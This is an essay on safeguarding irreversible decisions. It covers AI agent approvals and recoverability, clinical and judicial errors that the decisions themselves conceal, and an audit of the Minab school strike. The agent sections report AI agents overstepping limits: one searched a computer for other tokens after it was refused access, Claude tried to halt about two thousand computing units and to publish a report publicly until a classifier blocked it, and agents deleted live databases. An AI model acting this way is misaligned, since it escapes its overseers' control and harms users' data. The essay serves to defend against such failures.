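Suppose an agent asks for approval 500 times a week and its user spends ten seconds on each request. That takes 83 minutes. If only five of the actions are irreversible, the user could let the other 495 go ahead without approval and spend ten minutes on each of the five, for a total of 50 minutes.

The second scheme is safer only if the sorting sends enough of the dangerous mistakes to the user. Let s be the share of mistaken irreversible actions that the sorting recognises, L the share of these that a long review catches, and Q the share that quick reviews catch. The second scheme stops more mistakes if

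s × L > Q

If a long review catches 80 per cent of mistaken irreversible actions and a quick one catches 13.6 per cent, the sorting has to select only 17 per cent of the mistaken actions for long review to catch as many as a quick review of every action would. If a careful user catches 60 per cent in ten seconds, the sorting has to select 75 per cent.

The value of s has to be estimated from mistaken actions, because they can be harder to recognise than ordinary irreversible ones. A system might correctly flag 99 of 100 deliberate deletions of live databases but miss a deletion that the agent wrongly describes as removing duplicates. The agent should not classify its own actions, because a mistake about the target would also lead it to misclassify the action. The system should treat an action as irreversible if it cannot identify the action's target or backup.

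False alarms also take up the user's time. If the system wrongly flags four of the 495 reversible actions, the user has to do nine reviews, which take 90 minutes, more than the original scheme took. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent, which would be about two of the 495. If the rate were much higher, the user would be tempted to shorten the reviews until they were no better than the old prompts.

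Ten minutes is useful only if the reviewer has information to examine. A prompt that asks permission to delete a volume with a long identification number gives her almost none. It should include the database's name, when someone last used it, what depends on it, and the date of the newest backup that staff have successfully restored. This information should come from the hosting system, because the agent may be wrong about all of it. Crane also proposes confirmation by a separate route, such as a text message, because an agent can type "DELETE" into a confirmation box itself.

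Users may also pay more attention when reviewing a plan than when reviewing single commands. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the best way to do a task rather than danger. Even if a user approves a plan to "remove duplicates", the later commands may still remove other things.

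### Making a mistake recoverable

The most reliable way to reduce the number of difficult approvals is to make fewer actions irreversible, and most methods for doing this are older than AI agents.

Delayed deletion provides a recall period like those described earlier. Abdelwahab describes how this works on Railway's website in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The system schedules the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If one of them cancels, it restores the volume; otherwise, it erases the data. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before the office opens. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay. In the code Abdelwahab published, a request that omitted either the instruction to delay or the user's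 name led to immediate deletion. It would be safer to delay every deletion unless a person specifically overrides the delay.

A backup needs its own location and credentials so that one command cannot destroy both the data and its backup. After his accident, Grigorev set up backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automated process creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it, which shows that the backup opens but would not reveal every kind of damaged data. Even with daily backups, up to a day's work can be lost, and restoring an old copy can erase newer data. Replit requires users to type "restore" before going back to a scheduled backup. It keeps the current data, but users need help from its support staff to recover it.

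Running an agent's commands on a copy first limits the harm its mistakes can do. An engineer can have the agent delete the duplicates in a test system, check what was deleted, and only then run the same commands on the live system. The agent must not be able to reach live data from the copy. Lemkin's development database was also his live one, and the PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it used a token that gave it access to live data. Even a properly separated copy can send real emails if it contains real addresses.

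A spending limit caps the loss from payments that cannot be reversed. If an agent may spend $200 a day and nobody checks the account from Friday evening until Monday morning, it can lose at most $800, four days' allowance. Limits also work for other actions. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes on roughly two thousand computing units at once before a classifier intervened. A limit of 20 an hour would have contained the damage even if the classifier had missed the attempt.

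Narrow credentials prevent an irreversible action altogether. An agent that updates web addresses should have a token that can do only that and expires when the task ends. Other credentials should be stored where the agent cannot read them, because agents look for them. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent that was refused access began searching the computer for other tokens. Narrow credentials take more work to set up, and the agent will sometimes stop because it lacks a credential it needs. A person must then decide whether to grant more authority, which is a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of routine commands.

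### What no backup can bring back

None of these methods can take back a message that someone has read. Mail software can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, but after delivery the sender can only write again. If an agent publishes a password, the password's owner can change it, which prevents further use but does not undo anything a thief has already done. A patient cannot replace a medical history that strangers have read. Restoring the PocketOS database did not help the customers who had arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, when the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

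Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

For actions like these, the agent can do the preparation and leave the last step to a person. It can draft the email or fill in the payment form, while that person keeps the credential needed to send it. The person should approve the exact text, recipient and attachments, and the approval should lapse if any of them changes.

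## Measuring errors that the decision itself conceals

Some irreversible mistakes produce no complaint because the act removes the evidence that would have shown it was wrong. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have recovered, the patient dies, which seems to confirm their prediction. By contrast, when an AI agent deletes the wrong database, customers usually complain within hours. An organisation that counts only the mistakes it hears about will think it is safer than it is, and cannot tell whether its checks work.

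The gaps in the evidence can also bias what people learn. Doctors see every patient they kept alive in vain, but they never see which patients would have woken if treatment had continued for another week, so they learn from experience to stop sooner.

### Withdrawing life support after a cardiac arrest

Many people remain unconscious after doctors restart their hearts, and most of those who die in hospital do so after a decision to limit or withdraw treatment. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, tried to estimate how many of them might have lived. They studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation and went to one American centre. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 were brain-dead or left still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died in ways that leave their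 chances of recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because they expected severe brain damage. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, but doctors may have held back some treatments from them too.

Thirty-eight international experts reviewed the 1,431 deaths in groups of three or four. Each expert independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 913 cases (64 per cent), at least one expert put the chance at 1 per cent or more.

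That does not mean that 64 per cent of the patients would have recovered. The experts agreed on a chance of at least 1 per cent for only 227 patients (16 per cent), and on at least 10 per cent for only 18. A larger group of experts is also more likely to include an optimist. Still, at least one expert gave a chance of 10 per cent or more to 203 patients, and if the most hopeful expert was right each time, the expected number of recoveries among them would be at least 20.

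The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The lowest estimate for any of them was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of recovery, so the experts could recognise patients who would do well. Nobody can check their estimates for the patients who died, and the experts made those estimates knowing that the patients had died. They had also learned to judge such cases without ever finding out what would have happened if treatment had continued, so they may share the treating doctors' pessimism. Without expert judgements, however, the data show only that between 26 and 86 per cent of patients would have done well with continued treatment.

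Better evidence comes from hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment, because doctors there see what happens when it continues. Elmer and colleagues cite studies from places where law or custom discourages withdrawal, including a Korean network's test of the 2020 European method for predicting outcomes. According to *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, the European criteria had a false-positive rate near zero in several European and Asian studies, so hardly any patient who recovered had met them. Doctors who apply the whole method therefore seem to make few mistakes. But Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors who think a case hopeless may reduce the intensity of treatment even if they do not withdraw it.

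The current version of the method is in the 2025 guideline of the European Resuscitation Council and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine. Doctors should wait at least 72 hours after resuscitation before predicting a poor outcome for a patient who is still comatose. They then need at least two signs that agree, such as:

- pupils and corneas that do not react
- a severely abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity
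- no response in the brain when doctors stimulate a nerve
- a high blood level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release
- widespread damage on a brain scan.

*The neurological phoenix*, a review of the guideline, adds that doctors must first rule out other explanations for the signs and should keep observing a patient whose results are inconclusive.

Requiring two bad signs may not prevent an error if one cause can produce both. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* lists sedation as a source of error for both the EEG and the eye reflexes, so a heavily sedated patient might show two bad signs because of the sedation alone. The paper does not list sedation as a problem for the nerve test, so that test is a more independent check on the other two. It is not fully independent, though, because low body temperature can distort both the nerve test and the EEG.

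Doctors do not always wait to see whether a patient will wake. At the American centre, half of the treatment withdrawals for expected brain damage came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. Among the patients who recovered, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake. The true share of late wakers is probably higher, because a patient who would have woken on the sixth day cannot do so if treatment stopped on the third. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a retrospective study, found that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis. The guideline now recommends longer observation for such patients.

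### What a prediction model learns from such records

Suppose 100 patients share some feature, and ten of them would recover with full treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90, including nine of those ten, so the records show one survivor in 100. A program trained on these records will predict a 1 per cent chance of recovery for similar patients, although the real chance with full treatment is 10 per cent. If the hospital then withdraws treatment from all such patients, next year's records will show no survivors, and the program will look accurate because the hospital followed it.

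Leaving out the patients whose treatment stopped does not reliably solve the problem. In this example it would give the right answer, one in ten, but only because the ten patients still on treatment happened to be typical. In practice, doctors are more likely to keep treating patients who look stronger.

*The semi-quantitative cardiac arrest brain ischemia (CABI) score for magnetic resonance imaging* reports on a score meant to use brain scans to predict recovery. Of the 90 patients in the study, 77 did badly, but doctors had withdrawn treatment from 63. The median time after cardiac arrest was five days for the scan and 5.9 days for the withdrawal. If the doctors saw the scans before deciding, the score may partly predict how doctors respond to a bad scan.

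Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients and still pass a common test of accuracy after a hospital adopts it. In their hypothetical example, a centre gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and stops treating those with a poor outlook. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

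Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With slow-growing tumours, 60 per cent survive six months with or without radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive with it and 20 per cent without it. The centre used to treat everyone, so the two groups had survival rates of 60 and 40 per cent. Under the new policy the rates are 60 and 20 per cent. This wider gap makes the model better at telling survivors from non-survivors. The usual measure of this, the area under the curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71, while 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

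A useful model can also appear to become less accurate. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have one, and the predictions look too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model's predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model is useless for decisions, because using it has changed nothing.

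The proofs assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Decisions about life support are more complicated, but a hospital should still compare how patients fare with and without the model, preferably in a randomised trial, instead of checking whether its predictions came true.

### Estimating how many people on death row are innocent

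Courts do not know how many innocent people they have convicted. The Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia once put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027 per cent. That figure came from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, including those for burglary and tax evasion. The calculation counts every undiscovered wrongful conviction as correct.

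Death sentences allow a better estimate, because lawyers and courts re-examine them far more thoroughly than other convictions. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, used Justice Department records of the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. Legal proceedings begun by the end of 2004 had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6 per cent. But some prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two, and the authorities had moved 36 per cent of the total to ordinary prison terms. Once prisoners no longer faced execution, their exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of what it had been, because their cases received much less attention.

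The researchers therefore estimated how many prisoners would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research for studies that some patients leave early. For each period, it compares the number of exonerations with the number of prisoners still under threat. Suppose a state has 1,000 people on death row. In the first ten years, courts exonerate ten and then move 500 to ordinary prison terms. In the next ten years, they exonerate ten of the remaining 490. The simple rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. Survival analysis multiplies the chances of getting through each period without exoneration (0.99 × 0.98), which gives about a 97 per cent chance of not being exonerated and so a cumulative exoneration rate of about 3 per cent. With the real data, the rate reached 4.1 per cent after 21.4 years (95 per cent confidence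 interval 2.8 to 5.2).

The method assumes that prisoners who left death row would have had the same chance of exoneration as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt this. They think executed prisoners were less likely to be innocent, because courts and lawyers examine cases most closely as an execution approaches. Prisoners with reduced sentences were probably more likely to be innocent, because judges sometimes reduce a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, though the evidence for this is largely anecdotal. In a second calculation, the researchers assumed no exonerations among the executed and twice the average rate among prisoners with reduced sentences. This gave an estimate of 4.4 per cent. If the prisoners with reduced sentences had only the average rate, the same formula would give about 3.3 per cent.

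Exoneration is also a legal finding, and some exonerated people may be guilty. If one in five were, the estimate would fall to 3.3 per cent. But the method also counts as guilty every innocent prisoner whom nobody managed to clear. It assumes that every prisoner with a plausible claim of innocence gets a legal campaign, and that the campaign succeeds if the prisoner is innocent and stays under threat of execution for 21.4 years. A reviewer suggested modelling a process in which only some prisoners get such a campaign. Gross and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable test, but it would need more complete data.

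The last part of the estimate also depends on only 216 prisoners, those who stayed on death row for longer than 21.4 years, so one more exoneration at that stage would have added about 0.4 percentage points. "At least 4.1 per cent" is therefore a little too firm. But a rate of 3 to 5 per cent is well supported, and even 3 per cent is more than 100 times Scalia's figure.

Gross told the Death Penalty Information Center that the result implied that more than 200 innocent people had been sentenced to death since 1973, besides the 138 already exonerated. He said most of them had been resentenced to life in prison. Applying the 4.1 per cent to the 1,320 people executed since 1977 would mean that more than 50 were innocent, but Gross and his colleagues do not do this. They believe the real number is lower, though they consider it "all but certain" that several of those executed were innocent.

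### Why repeated appeals can miss the same error

American courts review almost every death sentence repeatedly, yet exonerations have taken ten years on average. If five courts each independently caught half of the wrongful convictions that reached them, only about 3 per cent would survive. But if 40 per cent of wrongful convictions depended on evidence that no appeal court re-examines, such as a mistaken eyewitness account or a faulty fire report, all of these would survive any number of appeals. With 3 per cent of the rest also surviving, about 42 per cent of wrongful convictions would remain after five appeals.

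Appeal courts mostly ask whether the trial followed the law, and they usually work from its record. They may notice that a judge misdirected the jury but not that a witness identified the wrong man. New evidence can expose such a mistake, but it is scarce. Only 18 of 142 death-row exonerations since 1973 resulted from DNA tests after conviction.

A compromise can also hide the error. When a judge who has doubts about a conviction reduces a death sentence to life in prison, the campaign to clear the prisoner often ends. An organisation that settles a doubtful case with a milder decision should therefore record the doubt and make somebody responsible for resolving it.

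### How many clean cases are enough

If a process makes a mistake with probability p, its chance of making none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if nobody has found an error in n cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. For example, if nobody has found an error in 300 cases, the error rate could still be 1 per cent.

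Showing that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or 600 years at the 50 decisions a year in the earlier example. An organisation that found a single error would need about 47,000 cases. The cases also have to resemble the ones that matter, since thousands of quiet nights at a missile-warning centre reveal little about how its staff would judge an alarm during a crisis.

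A case counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a mistake. If reviewers detect only a fifth of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after n cases with no detected errors rises from 3/n to 15/n, so a bound that would have taken 30,000 cases takes 150,000. If reviewers can't detect any errors, no number of cases is enough to show that the error rate is low.

Many of the signs that doctors use after cardiac arrest have a reported false-positive rate of 0 per cent. If none of the 100 patients who recovered in a study had the sign, the true rate could still be 3 per cent. Families instead need to know how many patients with the sign would recover. To show that fewer than one in 100 would, researchers need about 300 fully treated patients with the sign, none of whom recovered. Absent eye reflexes appear in only about 20 per cent of patients with poor outcomes, so finding 300 would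 take about 1,500 such patients, not counting those whose treatment doctors withdrew.

### People miss what they rarely see

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for targets that appeared in 50, 10 or 1 per cent of images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. So an organisation that tests its reviewers on cases half of which contain an error may greatly overestimate how many errors they will catch at work.

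Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same effect in people trained for the job. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for illegal items. The players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

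*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not reliably change. Some of this reluctance is sensible, since a suspicious shape in a bag is less likely to be a weapon when weapons are rare. But a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless bag search, and a screener who says "no" out of habit is not weighing those harms.

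The shift was larger when people were told after every image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the habit of saying so. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Few studies tested targets rarer than 1 per cent, although targets are that rare in cancer screening and baggage checks.

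*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices did not miss rarer lesions more often, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Some misses happen because people press the wrong button. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep pressing the same button can answer too quickly. Letting them correct their last answer would help with these errors, but not with misses caused by ending the search too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

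### Planting errors to find out who catches them

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training. The airport knows where every planted threat was, so it can count the misses, which it cannot do from ordinary records.

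Planted tests may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for two rare letters, T and O, and added extra images that contained a target. When every planted target was the same letter, students found more real targets of that kind but no more of the other. In an eye-tracking experiment that planted one letter four times as often as the other, the share of real targets that students found rose from 68 to 76 per cent. Students looked first at objects resembling the letter planted more often, but did not inspect more objects.

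An airport that plants only guns may therefore get better at finding guns while learning nothing about how often its staff miss a new kind of explosive. The tests can have other drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker's tests did not increase false alarms, but his students were looking for simple letters. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

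Anyone who plants a test in a process with irreversible consequences also needs a reliable way to stop people from acting on it. The separation between tests and live operations can fail, as it did in 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on live American missile-warning screens.

### Other ways to look for hidden errors

No single method is enough, because each leaves out a different group of mistakes.

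| Method | What it can measure | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted tests | The share of known kinds of error that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Near-miss reports | Which errors people caught, and at which stage | Errors that nobody noticed or reported |
| Review of cases not acted on | How often the case for acting was wrong when nobody acted | Errors in cases where people always act |
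| Blind re-judgement of old cases | How often competent people disagree about the same file | Faults in the file itself, and beliefs that all the reviewers share |

Near-miss reports are easy to collect, but their number is hard to interpret, since a rise may mean more errors or more honest reporting. Managers who punish the people who report will soon receive fewer reports, whatever happens to the number of errors. The reports are more useful when combined with tests that use planted errors. If the final check catches 90 per cent of planted errors, and staff report nine real errors caught there in a year, then about ten real errors reached the check and about one got through. This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones and that staff report everything they catch.

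Reviewers can estimate how often people wrongly recommend an irreversible act by studying cases where the recommendation was not carried out. Some families, for example, insist on continuing treatment when doctors expect no recovery. If six of 200 such patients recover, the doctors were wrong in 3 per cent of these cases. But families may insist more often when a patient is young, so the figure may not apply to the patients whose treatment stopped. A hospital could get a fairer sample by choosing at random which borderline patients receive another week of treatment before anyone decides whether to stop. Such a trial would need the families' consent and would prolong treatment for some patients who have no prospect of recovery.

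In a blind re-judgement, new reviewers see the original evidence but not the first verdict or the outcome. The rate at which they disagree gives a minimum for their error rate. If two reviewers give opposite yes-or-no answers on 20 of 100 cases, one of them must be wrong in each of the 20, so at least 20 of their 200 answers, or 10 per cent, are wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because both reviewers may be wrong about the same cases. For example, ten fire experts who trust the same discredited theory will all confirm a mistaken finding of arson based on it.

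People who later review an irreversible decision can use only the evidence that survives it. Before anyone carries out the decision, someone should record the estimated probability that it is right, the reasons, and what discovery would show that it was a mistake. Someone who had no part in the decision should receive the surviving samples, scans or logs. Engineers who delete a database can also log any programs that still try to access it. An attempt the following month may be the first sign that someone still needed the data.

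## Tracing how a chain of checks failed: three military decisions

When someone discovers an irreversible mistake, the organisation needs to know which of its checks failed and why. Otherwise it may add a new check that would have failed in the same way. Military decisions are useful for showing how to trace such failures, because they pass through many people and usually leave records.

### How to audit a decision

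An auditor begins by listing the checks in chronological order. The list should start with the earliest record the decision relied on, which may be years older than the meeting that approved the act. For each check, the auditor asks what it should have caught, what information and time were available for it, and whether it could have stopped the act. The list should also include any check that people wrongly believed existed, since they may have taken less care because of it.

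The answers point to different remedies. If a reviewer never received the evidence, training her to judge it better will not help. If she had the evidence but only two minutes to read it, she needs more time or fewer cases. If she objected and a manager ignored her, she needs more power. It is fair to blame her judgement only if she had all three. Investigators are often tempted to start with her judgement anyway, because the last person to act is the easiest to identify.

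The auditor then asks whether the act would still have gone ahead if that one check had worked. The answer can be no for several checks in the same case. If an engineer misread a log and his manager signed the deletion without looking, either of them could have saved the database, so there is no point arguing over which was the real cause.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, so the auditor should also look at other cases that the same check handled. If a database marks 900 of 1,000 records as old, a commander who ignores the mark on the record that proves fatal has treated it like the 899 others. Ignoring that mark is much harder to excuse if the database marks only five records.

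### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once belonged to the Corps. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports 156 deaths, including 120 of the school's 403 pupils. United Nations investigators counted 157, including 123 children, and Iranian state media reported higher figures.

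The fullest account of what went wrong is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They spoke anonymously and said they could not share everything they knew. Outsiders cannot check their account against the documents, though it may well be accurate.

The Pentagon has not published its own report. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, and in July senators asked for the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A week after the Reuters report, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) said that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but later reports contradict this. The officials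 said in September that the full report had been almost complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but this achieves little while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. ABC Color reported that by 27 November, more than three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions.

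The audit below follows the anonymous accounts, so its entries are allegations until the Pentagon publishes its evidence.

| Check | What it should have caught | What reached it | Time it had | Could it stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the target database | That the site had become a school | Satellite images showed the change | About nine years | Yes, by correcting the entry |
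| An analyst's note | The same change | The analyst saw it in 2019 | Nearly seven years | No, because targeting staff did not receive it |
| Warnings on old records | Entries too old to trust | The age of the entry | Not known | No, commanders could approve the target anyway |
| Maven, the targeting software | Disputed | The old classification | Minutes for much of the work on target lists | Not known |
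| Imagery specialists and lawyers | Signs of civilian use | Not known | Less than usual | Not known |
| Civilian-protection team | Children at the site | Nothing | None | Not known |
| Commanders | Any doubt that earlier checks had raised | Reportedly, warnings about old records | Less than usual | Yes |

### The record and the note

In 2013 the school and the military base were part of one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, and an image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. ARY News, summarising the New York Times, reported that Central Command (Centcom, the US headquarters for the Middle East) worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

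One analyst correctly identified the change in 2019, but logged it in a system that had no connection to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Asking more people to consult the main database after that would have added little, because they would all have found the old classification and nothing to contradict it. This is the common-cause failure described earlier. An organisation can test for this fault with little effort by picking fifty corrections that its staff have logged over the years and checking how many reached the record that decision makers use.

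### Were there warnings?

According to SAN, an American news site, CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's systems had marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

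SAN's account leaves unclear whether the school's entry carried such a warning. It opens by saying that commanders disregarded warnings about this site, but its fuller description mentions only "some" records. The difference is important because, if the school's entry had a warning and the commanders saw it, they had the relevant information and the power to wait. A general caution that many records were old would have given them much less information about any one target. Neither SAN nor the officials say how many records had warnings, which would help to settle the question.

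The officials also said that some Centcom staff expected the Maven software to point out old information, which doesn't fit easily with the reported warnings. If the databases already marked old records, those staff may never have seen the marks. Perhaps the warnings stayed in the databases while people worked in Maven, or perhaps Maven displayed them and people stopped noticing. The connection between the systems needs repair if the warnings never reached Maven. If people saw them and carried on, somebody should have had to explain in writing why the strike could not wait.

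### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources and helps officers select targets and coordinate attacks. The officials said some staff relied on it too much. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The school's site went into Maven with its old classification and "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. That wording doesn't make clear whether the software ranked the site highly or people picked it from a list the software had assembled.

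Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises.

Both sides could be right. Software can meet its contract and still make a process less safe if staff believe it performs a check that it doesn't, because each person then leaves that check to the software. Nobody has explained where the expectation came from. It may have been reasonable to assume that a program combining so many sources would detect when two of them disagreed, but the software could do so only if it received the 2019 note or recent images of the site.

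Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. The check was therefore technically possible, but that is not evidence that Palantir had promised it before the strike. The new feature could also strengthen the expectation that caused the failure. Before relying on the feature, Centcom should plant outdated entries in a training copy of the database and count how many it flags.

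### The people who might have noticed

After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. They mapped the area around a target, estimated who would be there and suggested less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. According to a ProPublica report cited by SAN, about 200 people once worked on this mission, and the administration eliminated around 90 per cent of it. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, though Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign.

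No member of such a team reviewed the school's site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Such reviews were customary but not compulsory, so no one had to approve skipping this one. The officials could not say whether a reviewer would have flagged the school. A reviewer who looked at recent images probably would have, because the painted walls and the playground were visible in commercial satellite images. With only the database entry, the reviewer would probably have missed the school like everyone else.

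US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a reviewer needs half an hour to compare one target with recent images and search other systems for notes about it, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Fifty analysts could finish in ten hours each, the old team of ten in just over a working week, and one person in more than twelve working weeks. The half-hour is a guess, and some targets would take much longer. But a force planning an attack of this size could probably have done a basic check if it had assigned enough staff before the order came.

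Adding targets also makes a mistake more likely. If each target has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, an attack on 1,000 targets has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. Planners who double the number of targets have to halve the error rate to keep the expected number of mistakes the same. But the officials say the demand for an overwhelming first blow left less time to finalise each target.

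The urgency was partly the planners' own choice. Surprise helps against aircraft and people who may leave, but a building stays where it is, so planners can check the images again before attacking. If they wanted to catch somebody inside, though, waiting might have lost them the chance.

### What the UN mission concluded

In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it. The officials' account instead stresses an old classification of the building. If the mission is right, there were two false or doubtful claims to check, what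 the building was and whether the commander was there, and an up-to-date map would have corrected only the first.

The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the compound next door. More accurate missiles would therefore not have saved the children.

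The officials described an accumulation of small failures, but the mission said the failure to verify the target was worse than negligence, because the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also found no sign that anyone used the school for military purposes.

The findings are better evidence of what the building was and what hit it than anonymous briefings are, because they are published and the mission's experts are independent of both governments. They are weaker evidence of what American commanders knew. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The claim of recklessness would be much stronger if the Pentagon's records showed a warning on the school's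 own entry. The White House dismissed the findings, and the State Department said it gave them no credibility, but neither published evidence against them.

### The Chinese ship

In a second case, a late check worked. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that US forces in the Middle East prepared earlier in the year to intercept a Chinese vessel because an intelligence report said it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after they found that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the material.

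This account relies entirely on four sources whom CNN did not name. CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying, and Centcom did not immediately comment. One of the sources said that the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship by force could have been dangerous, but one unnamed person's opinion is weak evidence of how close war was.

If the sources are right, AI introduced the false claim, whereas at Minab the error was already in the database years before the war. The analyst was the first check and could have compared the chatbot's answer with the document or image it described. Everyone who handled the report after that depended on somebody going back to the original evidence.

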